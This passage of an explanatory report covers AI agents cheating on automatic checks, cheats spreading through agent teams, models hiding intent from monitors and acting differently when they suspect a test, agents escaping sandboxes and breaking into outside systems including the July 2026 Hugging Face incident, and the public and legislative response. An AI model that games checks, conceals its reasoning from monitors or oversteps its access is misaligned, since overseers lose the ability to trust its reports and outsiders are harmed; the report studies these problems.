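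Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put copies of it in teams that shared a record of each member's work, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted that work. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and been accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A company that tested the model only by itself would have little warning of how it behaved in a team.

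Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats but left them in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats for two reasons: acceptance acts as permission, and the record gives them a method that works. If the second reason is right, a group's cheating may depend on its most inventive member, because the others only have to recognise a useful trick.

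The effect varied by model but did not track capability. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

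Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last. All the tasks were programming problems, most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

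### How often, how bad and how well hidden

People in this debate often quote a cheating rate as if it measured danger. A rate measures only how often cheating happens. The harm also depends on how severe each case is, how hard it is to detect, and how much work people give the system. In this invented example, a company replaces an older system with one that cheats a tenth as often:

| | Older system | Newer system |
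|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 1 million | 20 million |
| Share of tasks with cheating | 10% | 1% |
| Cases of cheating | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share that people catch in time | 90% | 75% |
| Cases that people miss | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Average damage from each missed case | $100 | $1,000 |
| Total damage | $1 million | $50 million |

The damage rises fiftyfold even though the rate falls by nine-tenths. Part of the increase comes from giving the new system 20 times as much work, but even with only a million tasks it would do $2.5 million of damage. This result depends on the assumption about severity. If a missed case still cost $100, the newer system would do $5 million of damage over 20 million tasks, or 25 cents per task, down from a dollar with the older system.

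The harm could become more severe because a more capable system can do more with the same access. AISI makes this argument about hacking, where one attempt on the wrong target could cause significant harm even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

Most known cases are still minor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which only 217 concern reward hacking. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the 3,607 cases negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4%, or 121 cases, severe. Nobody has verified the complaints. Severe cases may be rarer in ordinary use, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance.

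Serious cases can be common in hacking tests with internet access. AISI gave Mythos 5 such a test 43 times, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Serious cases can also be extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no case as bad as the four break-ins the company already knew about. That is a rate of about one break-in per 120 million transcripts. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system, so the rate is probably higher among those that did. The four cases still led Anthropic to revise its view of the danger. Anthropic's *System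 Card* (2026), published in September for a newer model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low".

One of the four break-ins took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. METR compared two ways of finding cheats in one collection of runs. Both methods found the same two cases, one found two more, and the other found a fifth, so a company using either method alone would have missed at least one. The US standards agency NIST therefore describes its cheating figures as what its tool detected, not as the true rate for any model.

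In 2025 METR thought o3's cheating did little harm, because the model usually described its trick openly and its programs failed in obvious ways. METR worried more about developers penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to avoid either cheating or the monitor, and the measured rate of cheating falls either way. Vaid cites an experiment of this kind, in which agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. METR suggested using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them, without punishing the model.

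### Low rates from models that suspect a test

A low rate is also harder to interpret if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiments. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that signs of such awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The figures come from tools that examine a model's internal activity, so they can include cases where the model wrote nothing about a test. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

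The more often a model suspects a test, the more its measured rate can understate what it does when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 3.1% of runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 43% of runs, it leaves in 5.4% of the others, which is still low. But if it suspects one in 95% of runs, it leaves in 62% of the others.

Awareness probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in Mythos 5.2. Under the same assumption, a rise in suspicion from one-third of runs to 43% would have lowered the measured rate from 39% to only about 33%, not 3.1%. But the audits and the sandbox test differ, and suspicion may have risen much more in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes, and that tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

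### Cheats that nobody trained against

Answering this question depends partly on counting cheating more reliably. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into ordinary computing tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or another AI having to judge. The paper also checks whether warnings in the instructions prevent cheats that the warnings don't mention.

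The best way to choose between the two predictions is to test models on unfamiliar ways to cheat. Outside testers could give several generations of one company's models the same tasks, hidden among real work so that the models have no reason to suspect a test. The tasks would contain both new types of loopholes and types the company had trained its models to avoid. The testers would run agents alone and in teams, and record how much damage each cheat could have done and whether the company's monitors caught it.

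If models are behaving better because they understand more, each generation should exploit fewer loopholes, both new and familiar. If only the familiar cheats become rarer, the company has corrected particular faults, and a more capable model may still find others.

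## Have these episodes changed public opinion and law?

People outside the field rarely follow how often AI agents cheat on tests, but they hear about the worst cases in the news. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to headlines, official letters and calls for new laws. By early December, the US Congress had passed none of the main bills before it, and the best available polls don't show that the break-in changed many people's minds. Americans were already worried about AI, often for other reasons.

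### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz measured how often the fear of losing control of AI came up in The New York Times between 1986 and 2016. They found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots in more than 3 million articles. Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked how optimistic it was and which hopes and fears it expressed.

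The share of the newspaper's AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. The number of such articles grew even faster, because the newspaper published many more articles about AI after 2009. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

The evidence is thin, because the workers found only 231 paragraphs mentioning a loss of control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 would be mistakes. Mistakes alone could produce the rise only if they became more common over time. Fast and Horvitz also found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

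One quoted article, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit their research, and another, from 2015, describes the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. None of the quoted examples is about an accident, so warnings from prominent people seem able to spread this fear even when there is no incident to report.

### What people thought before the break-in

National surveys on the subject became common in 2023. On 3 April, twelve days after the first open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Forty-six percent chose one of the two most worried answers, and 43% did so when YouGov asked the same question in November.

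Those figures are less dramatic next to people's fears of other threats to humanity. In another early YouGov survey, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 70% said so of nuclear weapons and 67% of world war. Concern about AI ending humanity was highest among the people who used AI tools most, at 63%, compared with 37% among those who never used them, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the fear.

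Public opinion has fluctuated since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level.

Many people who think AI will probably cause human extinction don't treat AI as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% held this view but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

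The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania has some of the best evidence about public opinion in the months before the break-in, because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. The second round ran from 16 June to 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, so the news can have affected hardly any of the answers.

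Between the two rounds, the share of people who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, the largest shift Annenberg measured. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance. Both rounds took place before the public had heard of OpenAI's runaway agents.

### Why the autumn polls don't settle it

After the break-in, pollsters asked many more questions about dangerous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government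 to keep AI under human control.

The events of July may not explain these results. In May, two months before the break-in, 71% of Americans had already told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The May and October results probably differ because the two pollsters recruited different people and asked the question differently, rather than because people became less worried after AI agents hacked a company.

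Wording can make an even larger difference. Four polls in 2026 asked about the same basic fear:

| When | Pollster or outlet | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Mid-September | The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About 67% |
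| Late September | Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October | ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) | There is a high risk of human extinction because of AI | 33% |

A person whose opinion never changed, for example that extinction is unlikely but possible enough to worry about, could answer all four polls honestly and count as frightened in two and unafraid in the others. The table therefore may not show a real trend, even though the share of people counted as frightened nearly tripled over the summer and then halved within a month.

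### The question that spans July

Quinnipiac University asked Americans before and after the break-in whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac called little changed.

Other repeated questions either stopped too early or started too long ago. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June whether they were more concerned than excited about AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics, ONS (2026), asked about risks and benefits in the same month. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023:

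| Pollster | What people said | Earlier result | Later result | Does it span the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No |
| ONS | More risks than benefits | 25% (August 2024) | 38% (June 2026) | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
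| YouGov, liberals | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | Yes, but it covers three years |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | Yes, but it covers three years |

Quinnipiac's result is evidence against a large change in general opinion, but the poll could easily have missed a small one. If a quarter of adults had heard a clear account of the break-in and one in ten of them had changed their answer, the national figure would have moved by 2.5 points. Annenberg interviewed about 1,300 people in each round, and its margin of error for a change between rounds was nearly 5 points.

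Quinnipiac also asked about daily life rather than loss of control. ABC News found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but only 49% thought it was bad for them personally. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work might be horrified by the break-in and still give the same answer as in March.

YouGov's question is closer to the fear of losing control, and the rise in worry there is entirely among liberals. Party politics might explain this better than an incident that everybody could read about. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, those figures were 44% and 56%, while the overall figure had barely moved. In between, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to Donald Trump, who opposes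 slowing AI development.

The Rutgers researchers may have better evidence than they have used so far. They surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so some people answered before OpenAI's admission on 21 July and others afterwards. Comparing these two groups, adjusted for any differences between them, would be far more informative about the break-in's effect on opinion than comparing the survey with 2024.

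### People who had never heard of it

Many people may have kept their opinions because they never heard about these episodes. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals to test arguments for AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants in July and August had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, and that many were horrified when they learned of it.

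In the first round, at the end of July, the firm tried to make catastrophe seem plausible by citing warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August round it described the break-in instead, and people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering and began to mention films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

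This is the most direct evidence that the break-in can persuade people, but it comes from small groups, and the firm was looking for messages that work. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, including a passage that acknowledged the "science fiction" nature of the risk. A pollster could test the effect properly by giving a random half of a national sample a short, neutral account of the break-in, then asking everyone the same questions.

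Engagious also found that people supported its proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. That fits the national polls. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

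Many people may worry more about jobs than about human control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that losing his job was his main concern, though he also mentioned *Terminator*.

### Who responded to the break-in

The quickest response was a demand for information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the company to share far more about what had happened. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the three outside investigators, posted a list of 13 things to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. OpenAI promised a technical report and published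 it about a month later, so public pressure probably helped produce some of the best evidence about the case.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published in August, describes two letters that officials sent to OpenAI on 3 August. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and told the company to preserve all related data. The leaders of the House of Representatives' cybersecurity subcommittee summoned Altman to a briefing and questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured its tests. Both letters named the incident, so it clearly prompted them. They could lead to investigations, but neither created a rule.

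In September, the leaders of some AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell, so Amodei also asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety with each other. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for an exemption.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers objected to the calls for a slowdown, so the break-in was at most an indirect cause of the suit. Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, but the suit gives executives a reason to be careful about coordinating, even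 on safety, which could make a voluntary slowdown harder.

### What Trump said, and when

President Trump's tone changed several times in ten weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, ABC News reported. The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that he had announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton.

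In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

His tone changed more than his policy, since none of these statements committed him to a binding rule. He was mostly answering the executives' warnings, and he mainly cited competition with China as his reason for resisting a slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But just under half said it was highly important for the government to promote competition with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats.

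The government used its strongest power over AI companies a month before the July break-in, so the break-in can't have caused that decision. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

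### Four proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill in September, as Reason describes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three others, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the four is law:

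| Proposal | What else it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
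| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Leave stronger state laws in force, as the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts also would, without setting binding federal safety standards |

These proposals are harder to trace to the break-in than the August letters are. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act resembles what signatories of the October 2025 letter had requested nine months before the break-in. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither idea depends on what OpenAI's agents did.

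The SAFE AI Act fits the break-in much more closely. Its liability clause describes Hugging Face's situation almost exactly, since a developer's models harmed an outsider without the developer intending it. Evaluators inside OpenAI might also have asked why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The match is only circumstantial evidence about the drafters' motives, because people had proposed liability and outside inspection long before July. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer.

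A requirement to approve models before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not have been enough by itself to stop the attacking agents, because most of them used an unreleased model. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would also need authority over what companies do with models before applying for approval.

### China's draft rules

Governments also make AI rules for reasons largely unrelated to incidents. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

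The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology already released as open source. Such rules determine who gets a technology, and they would not stop a Chinese company's agents from escaping a badly designed test. Rivalry with the United States explains the rules better than any loss of control does.

### Why most incidents bring only headlines

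Most AI incidents never reach a legislature. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence for 25, and agents and cybersecurity for 11. In one of the 11, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Atherton warns that these numbers partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so they don't measure how often each kind of incident occurs.

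*What Makes a Warning Shot?* examines why the July break-in at Hugging Face got officials' attention when earlier cases had not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. That attack did far more harm than the Hugging Face break-in but drew much less attention in Washington. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its sandbox and posted on public web pages, but it did so deep inside a 244-page document.

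According to the essay, presentation matters, and OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention to the summer's incidents by calling them important themselves. This is probably part of the explanation, but one of the essay's own examples counts against it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate most of an operation. The news made front pages but produced no law. Congress held one hearing, which also dealt with quantum and cloud computing.

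The 2010 flash crash led to new trading halts within about five weeks, under conditions that seem to have been missing in 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission already had authority over the exchanges and could see the price collapse in trading records, and a five-minute pause cost investors little. In July 2026, no regulator had comparable authority over tests inside an AI company, and OpenAI held most of the evidence. The proposed remedies would also slow an industry that the president wants to keep ahead of China's.

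Voters gave Congress little reason to act quickly. A politician risks little by ignoring an issue that 86% of people agree on if only 6% rank it among their top two. Data centres are different, because people can see them being built and know whom to complain to. They became an issue in major races before the November midterm elections. Far fewer voters had a personal stake in what happened to Hugging Face's servers.

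If Congress creates a regulator in the Commerce Department, the next serious incident could bring new rules much faster, because officials would not need a new law to get the authority and the evidence.
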